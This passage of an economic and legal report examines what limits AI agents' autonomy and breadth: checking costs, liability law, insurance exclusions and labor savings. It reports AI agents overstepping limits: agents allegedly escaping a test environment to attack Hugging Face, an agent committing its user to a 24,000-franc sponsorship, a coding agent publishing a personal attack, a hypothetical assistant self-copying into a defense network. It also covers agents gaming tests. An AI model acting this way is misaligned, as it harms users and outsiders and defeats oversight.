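These findings are compatible with short runs. An agent that starts when an email arrives, looks up an order and drafts a reply for an employee to approve works without human involvement during the task, but it takes only a few steps and a person checks the result. The Index also describes what products can do, while Pan and colleagues asked what builders had set up. Both the Index and the Dynatrace survey date from early 2026, so they can't show whether companies loosened their limits for later models.

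### Breadth within a job and across jobs

The chaining model has no variable for generality, but it implies that buyers have a reason to want some breadth. In the three-step example, if a narrower agent can do steps 1 and 3 but not step 2, the worker has to do step 2 by hand, no chain can form, and the job takes 35.4. The job also takes 35.4 with an agent that can do all three steps but needs a check after each one, because the worker is still better off doing step 2 herself. The time falls to 15.6 only if the agent can do all three steps and is allowed to work through them without those checks. Breadth and autonomy are therefore strong complements in this example, with a double difference of 19.8.

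This argument applies to neighboring steps in one job, so a product can cover every step of a workflow and still be narrow. An agent that handles insurance approvals benefits from being able to read a medical record, look up a policy and write a letter, but being able to design a circuit wouldn't help it.

The effort of building checks for different jobs favors narrow products. Pan and colleagues found that only 5 of the 20 teams they interviewed had test cases with known answers. One of the five wrote its cases from scratch with expert labels, and the others adapted material such as old support tickets. In regulated fields, where public data are scarce, collecting and labeling examples took months. Another team's clients each had their own tools and local ways of speaking, so a common test was impractical.

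van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, report similar difficulties from interviews with 19 practitioners in early 2025. Many relied on "vibe checks", which means trying the product and judging the answers by feel. What counts as a mistake also varied enormously. A tool that transcribes clinical conversations must not reverse a diagnosis, while a tool that writes math stories for schoolchildren has to hold their attention and still teach properly. A check for the first would be almost useless for the second.

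Suppose it costs $200,000 to build an automatic check for one kind of work, and the check saves $2 of human review per job. It pays for itself after 100,000 jobs. A vendor that sells one narrow product to many customers can reach that number and then let its agent run longer for all of them. A vendor that wants its assistant to work alone on fifty kinds of job needs fifty checks, or has to leave the checking to its users.

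Leaving the checking to users can work very well when a glance is enough. The first AI products to spread widely produced chat answers, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. A user who asks for a recipe and then a birthday poem checks each one differently, at no cost to the vendor. The cost of checking therefore favors both general assistants whose users look at every answer and narrow agents that work alone.

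General assistants have some ways to reduce this problem. A company with hundreds of millions of users could afford to build checks for the most common kinds of work and let its assistant act alone on those first. A general model can also judge outputs in many fields, which could make checks much less specific to one product. But in 2025, every interviewed team that used an AI judge still paired it with human review. Two of them sent doubtful cases to experts and sampled some of the rest, which reduces human checking but doesn't eliminate it.

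Checking only the end result is also a problem when a job crosses between functions. In the earlier example of a complaint that ends in a contract change, a billing clerk who approves the final amount may not notice that the agent misread a contract clause several steps earlier. The company could add a second reviewer, but it would lose part of the saving that made the chain attractive.

### Does competition reward unchecked work?

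In the chaining model, someone always checks the end of a chain, and if the check is too expensive, the employer gives the work to people. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that employers will often use AI anyway and skip the check.

They compare two costs for each task. The cost to automate is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls fast as both grow. The cost to verify is

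(wage × time until an error comes to light) / the checker's experience

A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, but a venture capital investment may take years to turn out badly. Experienced people can judge sooner whether something will go wrong, but they cost more. An expert who works twice as fast but costs three times as much per hour makes verification 50% more expensive.

A firm automates a task if AI costs less than a worker, and it verifies the result if checking fits within its budget. This gives four zones:

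| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Progress in AI moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but human checking doesn't get cheaper at the same rate and may even become more expensive. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so if AI takes over their tasks, fewer of them will become experts who can check its work. Catalini and colleagues conclude that more and more work will fall into the Runaway Risk Zone, and that the lack of affordable checking "does not stop deployment".

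A firm that considers only its own losses will skip a check that costs more than the errors it would prevent. If an agent gets 5% of jobs wrong and a perfect check costs $10, checking pays only when an error costs the firm more than $200. At an error rate of 1%, that threshold rises to $1,000. Some unchecked work will therefore spread simply because agents improve, which need not be bad. Catalini and colleagues worry about errors that harm other people or surface long after the firm has been paid. Their examples include software with a hidden vulnerability and an investment fund that earns steady returns by taking on a small risk of ruin.

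Their prediction also depends on how heavily firms are penalized for failures. They show that spending on verification falls to a minimum when firms face almost no penalty, whether through the courts, insurance premiums or lost reputation. As those penalties rise, or as a firm runs more agents, it has more reason to check. The result comes from a simplified version of their model that leaves out revenue. In the full version, a firm's output depends on how much of its agents' work it can verify, so it would have some reason to check even with no liability. The prediction fits best where customers can't tell good work from bad when they pay for it.

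*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose agents divert computing power to apparent achievements, such as passing a test without solving the problem. In the model, people are not necessarily better off if every firm spends more on verification while keeping the same AI capacity. Wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly undoes the reduction in diversion. People can be better off if all firms together instead shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification.

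Software offers the best data for testing whether firms give up checking. Programmers usually propose a change through a pull request, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the program. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents in public GitHub projects had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. If competition steadily eroded checking, the share should have risen.

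The quality of those reviews is less clear. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had asked the agent to write the code, compared with 21.5% of human ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a finding by Yu and colleagues that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, which looks like the fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

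*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) is less encouraging. Among 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects, 61% had no recorded review, and agents alone reviewed most of the rest. People left a recorded review on about 16%. They probably reviewed more than that, since a maintainer can read a change without commenting on it. The study also included pull requests that were never merged, which do no harm if unreviewed, while Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged ones.

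These studies don't show competition driving out review, at least in programming, where the people who merge bad code often have to fix it themselves and automated tests can do part of the checking. Catalini and colleagues expect the worst problems where errors take months or years to appear, and fields like investment advice have no comparable record of reviews.

Firms could get around the shortage of human checkers if AI could check AI's work. Catalini and colleagues doubt that it can, because similar models tend to have similar blind spots, so a second model may miss the first one's mistakes. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) compared 3,109 pull requests on GitHub by type of reviewer. Projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. People may have chosen to review the more promising changes, which would explain some of the gap.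 In a sample of 98 rejected pull requests reviewed only by AI, 60% had reviews in which at most 30% of the comments were useful.

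## How does liability affect what agents are allowed to do?

A company can estimate how much a human check of an agent's work is worth. Checking pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of checking

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its jobs wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of those errors. On a $50 refund, a check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $50 = $0.90. On a legal filing where a mistake costs $50,000, it prevents $900. If the reviewer costs $60 an hour, the company can justify spending 54 seconds on the refund and 15 hours on the filing. (Lawyers also have professional duties to check, whatever the sums say.)

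If the agent's error rate falls tenfold, to 0.2%, a check is worth only 9 cents on the refund but still $90 on the filing. A company may then stop reviewing most refunds but continue to review filings.

"Loss" here means what the company itself expects to pay. If other people bear 80% of the $50,000, the company will spend at most $180 on checking the filing, so it will skip a $400 check even though the check is worth $900 in total to everyone affected. Liability law, contracts and insurance all affect how much autonomy agents get by changing the company's share of the damage.

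Negligence law requires a similar comparison. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that the burden of a precaution must be weighed against the harm an agent could do at scale without human review. They conclude that a responsible director could not authorize an agent unless its authority was limited and could be revoked. They are promoting their own system for setting such limits, but weighing precautions against harm is conventional law.

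In the filing example, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors still leaves an expected loss of $100 per filing. A careful company may avoid that cost under negligence law, but under strict liability it always pays and may stop offering filings. Strict liability can therefore reduce both the range of tasks a product does and the number it does without review.

### Who pays for a mistake?

A loss can fall on the developer of the general model, the vendor whose product uses it, the company that deploys the product, or the person who deals with it. Contracts move the loss among them. A vendor can give a warranty, which promises that its product will perform in a certain way, or an indemnity, which promises to cover losses that someone else would otherwise bear. It can also cap its liability under either one. Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for an agent, and the contract caps the vendor's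 liability at one year's fees. If the agent causes a $500,000 loss, the company bears $440,000 of it even if the vendor was entirely at fault.

Outcome pricing protects the buyer much less than a warranty does, although the two look similar. A vendor that charges $2 for each resolved request forgoes that fee when its agent fails. If the agent wrongly gives a customer a $500 refund, the vendor may still collect the $2, because the customer is satisfied and the request counts as resolved.

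People who use agents can end up covering the losses themselves. JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13, 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting financial losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

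Yao would divide responsibility according to where the agent departed from what its user had authorized. The man had authorized the agent to arrange access to the event, but nobody had shown him the sponsorship. Yao proposes a duty of care for developers that includes verifying the user's constraints and keeping logs that would let a court reconstruct what happened.

If courts follow this approach, vendors have a reason to request approval even when users catch few mistakes, because a user who confirms a payment has arguably authorized it. Suppose an agent makes $1,000 payments and gets 2% of them wrong, and the vendor bears the whole loss. Adding a confirmation screen lets users catch only one error in ten, but shifts half of the remaining loss to them. The vendor's expected loss per payment falls from $20 to $9. Of that $11 reduction, $2 comes from caught errors and $9 from shifting losses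 to users. Frequent approval requests are therefore weak evidence that users effectively control an agent.

### Can a company blame the AI?

The best-known case so far is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt relied on wrong advice from the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares when he booked a flight to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, according to the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution*. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

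Sookman (2024) calls *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental development, because earlier law already dealt with liability for pre-programmed tools. McMillan notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The case was also about advice, so it did not address liability for an agent's actions.

The $650.88 award was too small to justify much checking by itself. If 2% of answers are wrong and checking catches 90% of those errors, it saves about $11.70 per answer if every misled customer claims, but only about 23 cents if one in fifty does. Bad publicity and legal fees could easily matter more to an airline than the damages.

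California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) puts a similar principle into statute, barring anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis listed a labor federation among the supporters, and Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed.

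The law does not by itself make anyone liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, and Yao points out that the law does not settle how to divide a loss between user and developer. Its main effect on autonomy is to remove an incentive for companies to let agents act without human approval. If a company could escape liability by showing that no person had approved the harmful act, its lawyers might advise against having anyone approve an agent's actions.

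Companies could still have a strong defense in arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, since nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do. Blycha and colleagues reply that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk.

California's suit against OpenAI will test a version of that argument. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models, by hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be confined to a test environment. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.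 It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

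The claims of unfair competition and public nuisance concern internal testing, so they have little direct bearing on companies that buy agents. A ruling for the state would mainly make very capable models more expensive to develop. That would affect vendors of both narrow and general products, since they often build on the same models.

### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains the most detailed new rules. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. This includes cloud software, as heise online's *EU directive* explains. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from December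 9.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts will consider its reasonably foreseeable uses, its instructions and any ability to keep learning after sale. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a claimant who shows that a defect is likely can rely on a presumption that it exists, which the manufacturer may rebut.

Liability can also reach the developer of the general model. If a defective component makes a product defective, the component's maker can be liable alongside the product's manufacturer. The component maker has a defense if the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. A model developer would presumably use that defense if a vendor gave its model dangerous tools. The businesses can seek shares of the loss from each other, but no contract can limit what they owe the injured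 person.

The directive doesn't cover many of the mistakes that office agents make. It compensates only individuals, for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used professionally. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so Moffatt could not have used it to recover his fare, and a company can't use it to recover mistaken refunds.

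The AI Liability Directive, a second proposal that the European Commission made on September 28, 2022, would have helped people bring other claims. It would have created a rebuttable presumption that an AI system caused the damage and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the plan, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. It formally withdrew the proposal that October.

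The question came up again in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules and a leading center-right member said the existing AI Act was enough, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

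### What insurers are excluding

Insurance reduces the loss a company expects to bear, so it reduces what the company will spend on checks. If a policy pays everything above the first $5,000 of a $50,000 loss, checking the filing is worth $90 to the company, compared with $900 without the policy.

Some insurers are removing this cover. By September 2026, thousands of commercial general liability policies already carried a standard generative AI exclusion from ISO, which drafts policy wording for US insurers (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). These policies typically cover injury and property damage that a business causes to others. Exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in professional services (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). But most insurers' policies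 don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) warns that this omission could lead to disputed claims.

The standard exclusion may leave gaps in cover for businesses that use generative AI in any workflow, possibly including those whose employees approve every draft. If so, an exclusion gives a company more reason to check the AI's work, because the company bears more of any loss, but switching to a less autonomous product doesn't restore the cover. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

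Insurance premiums that rose with an agent's autonomy would give buyers a more precise incentive to limit it. For example, an insurer could charge less if a person approved payments above a set amount. But the insurer would need to know how often agents fail and how much those failures cost.

Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with such evidence, told Hinton (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026) that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. She also said that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. She has a commercial interest in both claims. If she is right about the controls, insurers can't simply reuse the requirements they set for cyber insurance.

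### Limits on acts, uses and run length

Liability for an agent's acts mainly limits its autonomy. A company can require approval for acts that could be expensive, such as payments above $1,000, and leave the rest to the agent.

Liability for foreseeable uses mainly limits how general an agent can be. People ask a general-purpose assistant about medicines, electrical wiring and grief, and its developer can hardly claim that it didn't foresee these uses. Florida sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that the company aggressively marketed ChatGPT to the public while concealing serious risks, according to Fischer, in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The vendor of an AI travel agent can avoid much of this liability by making the agent refuse other subjects. Writing "for travel only" in the terms of service would probably help less, because courts in Europe will consider how people can be expected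 to use a product.

A narrow product can create a large liability. In July 2024, a US court allowed a claim to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday* that a vendor of AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. Screening applicants is a narrow task, but the same mistake can affect thousands of people.

Another of Yao's cases shows how a company could limit either dimension. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code was rejected. Its operator had reportedly allowed it to find bugs, propose changes, respond on GitHub and write blog posts, and had not reviewed the post. Requiring approval before publication could have stopped the post. Not allowing the agent to blog would also have prevented it, though the agent might still have attacked the maintainer in a GitHub comment.

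Limiting either an agent's autonomy or its range of tasks reduces liability, so companies tend to trade one for the other. Suppose the expected liability per job is $1 for a narrow agent working alone and $6 for a broad one. If human approval removes 90% of that liability, a broad agent that needs approval carries $0.60 per job, less than the narrow agent working alone.

| | With approval | Without approval | Added liability from autonomy |
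|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow product | $0.10 | $1.00 | $0.90 |
| Broad product | $0.60 | $6.00 | $5.40 |

Autonomy costs $4.50 more in a broad product, so liability lowers the double difference between the two features by $4.50. The chaining model of Demirer and colleagues gave the opposite result for neighboring steps in one job, where breadth let the agent continue without a check. For a buyer, the net effect probably depends on whether the extra breadth helps the agent finish the job or only gives it more ways to cause harm.

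Liability does not directly limit how long an agent can work. An agent can spend a week on a draft without harming outsiders if someone reads the draft before it is sent out. Long runs become expensive when the agent acts before anyone reviews its work and repeats a mistake until someone notices.

The author's own calculation shows how this limits run length. Suppose an agent processes invoices, and at each one there is a small chance e that it starts making a mistake, which then costs L on every invoice until the next check. A check costs t and always finds the problem. In a run of n invoices, the expected number of wrong ones is about e × n²/2, so the cost of checks and mistakes per invoice is roughly

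t/n + e × n × L/2

This is lowest at

n = √(2t / (e × L))

If a check costs $10 and each invoice has a 0.1% chance of starting a mistake, the best run between checks is about 141 invoices when each wrong invoice costs $1, about 14 when it costs $100, and one or two when it costs $10,000. Making mistakes ten times rarer makes the best run only about 3.2 times as long. The same improvement made it about ten times as long when errors only required a retry and every check took the same effort.

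### Insuring a narrow task

Liability can also help a vendor sell a more autonomous agent, if the vendor can guarantee the agent's work on one well-understood task. Suppose an agent pays $500 claims, a wrong payment loses the full amount, and the buyer thinks 2% of payments are wrong. A $5 check that catches 90% of errors would save an average of $9 per claim, so the buyer checks every claim. The expected cost is $6 per claim, with $5 for the check and $1 for missed errors.

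The vendor knows from millions of past claims that the real error rate is 0.2%. It offers to cover every wrong payment for an extra $1.30 per claim, which is more than its expected loss of $1. The buyer accepts, stops checking and saves $4.70 per claim. A vendor whose agent actually got 2% wrong would lose $10 per claim and could not match the price, so the guarantee is also evidence of quality. The vendor needs enough money to honor the guarantee, and a small company may need an insurer to back it.

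Guaranteeing every use of a general-purpose assistant would be much harder. A single price for guaranteeing refunds, tax returns and contracts would attract customers with the riskiest work, a problem insurers call adverse selection. The vendor could instead guarantee one task at a time, which would keep the product general but give it more autonomy only on the guaranteed tasks.

Insurers also have reason to be cautious even about narrow products, because a thousand such products may use the same general model, and one bad update could lead to claims on all of them at once.

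Liability sometimes gives buyers a reason to choose broader agents too. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies, and together they connect the home to a defense contractor's network. Each company's system appears to have stayed within its instructions, and some of the agents no longer exist. A business that connects narrow agents from five vendors could have the same trouble proving who caused a loss. If it buys the whole workflow from one vendor, it has one company to hold responsible.

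### Have products changed?

Liability's effect on particular products is harder to establish. Browser agents that ask permission before making a payment fit the checking rule, but vendors may have added that step because customers dislike surprise purchases. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limited their agents mostly to keep them reliable, which also reduces liability because unreliable agents produce more claims. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face attack, but it did so before California sued and would have had reason to anyway.

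The EU directive is a better test because it covers only some losses. If liability drives design, vendors should restrict consumer products that could injure someone more than business agents whose mistakes only lose money. This difference should be larger in Europe than in the United States. Even this comparison will be imperfect, because vendors have had two years to prepare since the EU published the directive in November 2024.

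## Do labor savings reward long tasks, general agents or both?

Checking costs and liability give companies reasons to limit what agents do. Saving wages is one of the main reasons they want agents at all. The saving on one task is

wage × hours replaced × success rate − computing − checking − correction

The success rate is the share of attempts that are good enough to use. A failed attempt replaces no hours of work, because a person still has to do the task. Correction is the cost of undoing failed attempts, averaged over all attempts.

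### Short tasks and long ones

Suppose an employee costs $60 an hour and an agent succeeds at 90% of the tasks she gives it. A 15-minute task would take $15 of her time. Computing costs $0.50, she needs four minutes to check the result, and a failed attempt takes her five minutes to undo. The saving is

$15 × 0.9 − $0.50 − $4 − 0.1 × $5 = $8.50

An eight-hour task would take $480 of her time. Computing costs 32 times as much because the task is 32 times as long, but the check takes only 20 minutes and a failure takes an hour to undo:

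$480 × 0.9 − $16 − $20 − 0.1 × $60 = $390

The long task saves 46 times as much as the short one. If checking and undoing had also taken 32 times as long, the long task would have saved 32 times as much, or $272. Savings grow faster than task length when the human work a task requires grows more slowly than the task itself.

However, agents often have lower success rates on longer tasks. If an eight-hour task is a chain of 32 15-minute tasks with independent errors, its success rate is that of one 15-minute task raised to the 32nd power.

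| Success on the 15-minute task | Saving | Success on the eight-hour task | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $8.50 | 3% | −$77 |
| 99% | $10.30 | 72% | $295 |
| 99.9% | $10.48 | 97% | $427 |

Raising the short-task success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases savings by 18 cents on the short task and by more than $130 on the long one. A company with only short tasks has little reason to pay for the more reliable agent. In this example, the long task saves more than 32 times as much as the short one once the agent gets about 99.3% of the steps right.

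The employee in this example checks only the finished task. If she spent four minutes checking each 15-minute step, checking would cost $128 instead of $20, though she would also catch some failures early. Labor savings therefore depend on both how long a task the agent can complete and how little supervision it needs, as the chaining model also implies.

Computing costs matter more when the labor saved is cheap. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 considered running costs negligible next to the pay of doctors or senior engineers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, is already too expensive for many tasks. Both can be true, because a computing bill above $9 would wipe out the saving on the 15-minute task but hardly matter for the eight-hour one.

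The formula does not include generality, so an agent that can only reconcile accounts saves as much on that task as an equally reliable one that can also design a bridge. The argument that wages reward generality applies to whole jobs rather than individual tasks.

### The tenth task

A job consists of many tasks. An agent that does nine out of ten frees a lot of time, but the company still needs someone for the tenth, which may also be the hardest. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating internal governance reviews, points out that a high success rate on routine cases doesn't show how expensive the exceptions are. If an agent handles 90% of cases, but the other 10% used to take 40% of staff time, it saves at most 60% of the hours.

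This is the basis of the "drop-in remote worker" argument. A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that a company could take on much as it does a remote employee, by giving it an email account, a login and a manager, without redesigning its work. The system would have to handle everything the job involves, including tasks nobody listed in advance, and work for weeks without approval for each step. Proponents expect companies to pay far more for autonomy, generality and long task horizons together, because only the combination saves a whole salary. Aguirre makes much the same claim.

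The following example shows how strong the effect could be. One employee earns $60,000 a year for ten tasks of equal length. When an agent frees some of her time, the company gets only half the wage value of that time, because it has less useful work to give her. If she has to supervise the agent, that takes half the time the agent would otherwise free. The right-hand column shows the saving per employee if the company has ten people in the same job and can give the remaining work to fewer of them, some part-time. The figures exclude the agent's price.

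| What the agent does | Saving with one employee | Saving per employee with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks, supervised | $13,500 | $27,000 |
| Ten tasks, supervised | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Nine tasks, unsupervised | $27,000 | $54,000 |
| Ten tasks, unsupervised | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Double difference | +$31,500 | +$3,000 |

With one employee, automating the tenth task is worth $1,500 if she supervises the agent and $33,000 if she doesn't, so breadth and autonomy are strong complements. With ten employees, nearly all of this effect disappears, because one person can do the tenth task for everyone. Nine narrow agents could also do the nine automated tasks, as long as passing work between them doesn't take up much of the time saved.

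The main reply to the whole-job argument is that companies can redraw jobs around what agents do. This reply is least convincing where a company has only one person in a role, or where the tasks left to people depend on knowing the work that agents have taken over. An account manager who calls a worried client needs to know what happened on that client's account, which someone who makes such calls for ten colleagues may not know.

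In a long-run version of their model, Demirer and colleagues let a company decide on job boundaries and AI use at the same time. A broad job costs more in wages because the worker needs more skills, while splitting it up means more handoffs between people. AI can make broad jobs cheaper by taking over the steps that required special skills, but it can also make handoffs easier, so the model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

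Freelance work is a good place to look for changes in how tasks are grouped into jobs, since clients define each project from scratch. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Companies with permanent staff will probably take longer to reorganize.

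An experiment by the business professor Ethan Mollick shows how a small amount of leftover work can keep a person involved. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes telling the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming public construction projects, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. He stopped before trading began, partly because he doubted that the model could handle sales and marketing. But he thought that with a few hours of human work a week, he could make a real attempt at the business. Mollick also notes that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many, and no remote worker of any kind can do the rest.

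### When one weak task spoils the rest

The examples so far add up the time spent on separate tasks, but in many jobs the value of one task also depends on how well someone does the others. For example, even an excellent analysis is worthless if it uses the wrong data. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and Michael Kremer studied it in a 1993 paper. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's explanation that making any one of these tasks more reliable raises the value of improving all the others.

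*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. The following example illustrates this with numbers made up for this report. A consultant splits 40 hours a week evenly among four tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours she spends on it. Her output is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 points, and every ten points are worth $1. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 10, for $1,400 a week per task.

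| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Value of output | Value minus machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 13.3 | $2,370 | $970 |
| 2 | 20 | $4,000 | $1,200 |
| 3 | 40 | $4,000 | −$200 |
| 4 | – | $1,000 | −$4,600 |

Automating one task leaves the company $30 worse off, but automating two leaves it $200 better off. Gans and Goldfarb call this bundled adoption. A buyer who tested one agent on one task would wrongly conclude that agents aren't worth the money.

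The table also shows that automating the last task, and so replacing the consultant completely, would reduce output from $4,000 to $1,000. Even if the machines were free, this would make sense only if she cost more than $3,000 a week. Automating the other three tasks has made her much more valuable in the fourth. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, and that forecasts that add up the tasks AI can do will overstate job losses when tasks are complements.

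The example exaggerates the benefit of extra time, because a presentation prepared for 40 hours isn't four times as good as one prepared for 10. Where quality soon stops improving with extra time, the company will give the consultant more projects instead, and it may then need fewer consultants.

O-ring production gives companies a reason to automate several tasks in a job at once, using either one broad agent or several narrow ones. It also weakens the case for automating the last remaining task, because that is where a person who can concentrate on it adds the most. The drop-in argument, by contrast, treats that task as the most valuable one to automate.

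Anthropic's experience fits the O-ring account fairly well. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Human attention became the bottleneck, because even nontechnical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They began building tools to monitor the agents instead. Hiring managers placed more weight on judgment and less on technical knowledge. But junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring, so the gains didn't reach everyone. Anthropic is an extreme case, since it builds the agents itself and its staff know them unusually well.

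### How much paid work can agents finish?

The best measure of the success rate on complete paid jobs is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. It contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects took over 6,000 hours of professional work and were worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each. The median project took 11.5 hours, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

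An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, in tests of models released in mid-2026, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it.

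| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at release, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last four scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The best rate rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months and more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, while the model's price fell by a fifth.

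These scores show roughly when such work starts to pay. On a $600 project, a success rate of 15.8% replaces $95 of paid work on average, which is less than the $150 computing budget that Fable 5 had for each project. A rate of 41.3% replaces $248, which would leave $98 per project for checking and correction after the same $150 budget. The budget is a cap, so most projects should cost less to run, but the agents may also succeed more often on the cheaper projects.

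The Center for AI Safety also found that agents were no less likely to succeed on the projects that took professionals longer. Agents finished some digital art and coding that would take people hours, but failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. The 32-step calculation above is therefore too pessimistic for this kind of work. If a 30-hour project is no harder for an agent than a three-hour one, buyers have good reason to give it the 30-hour project first.

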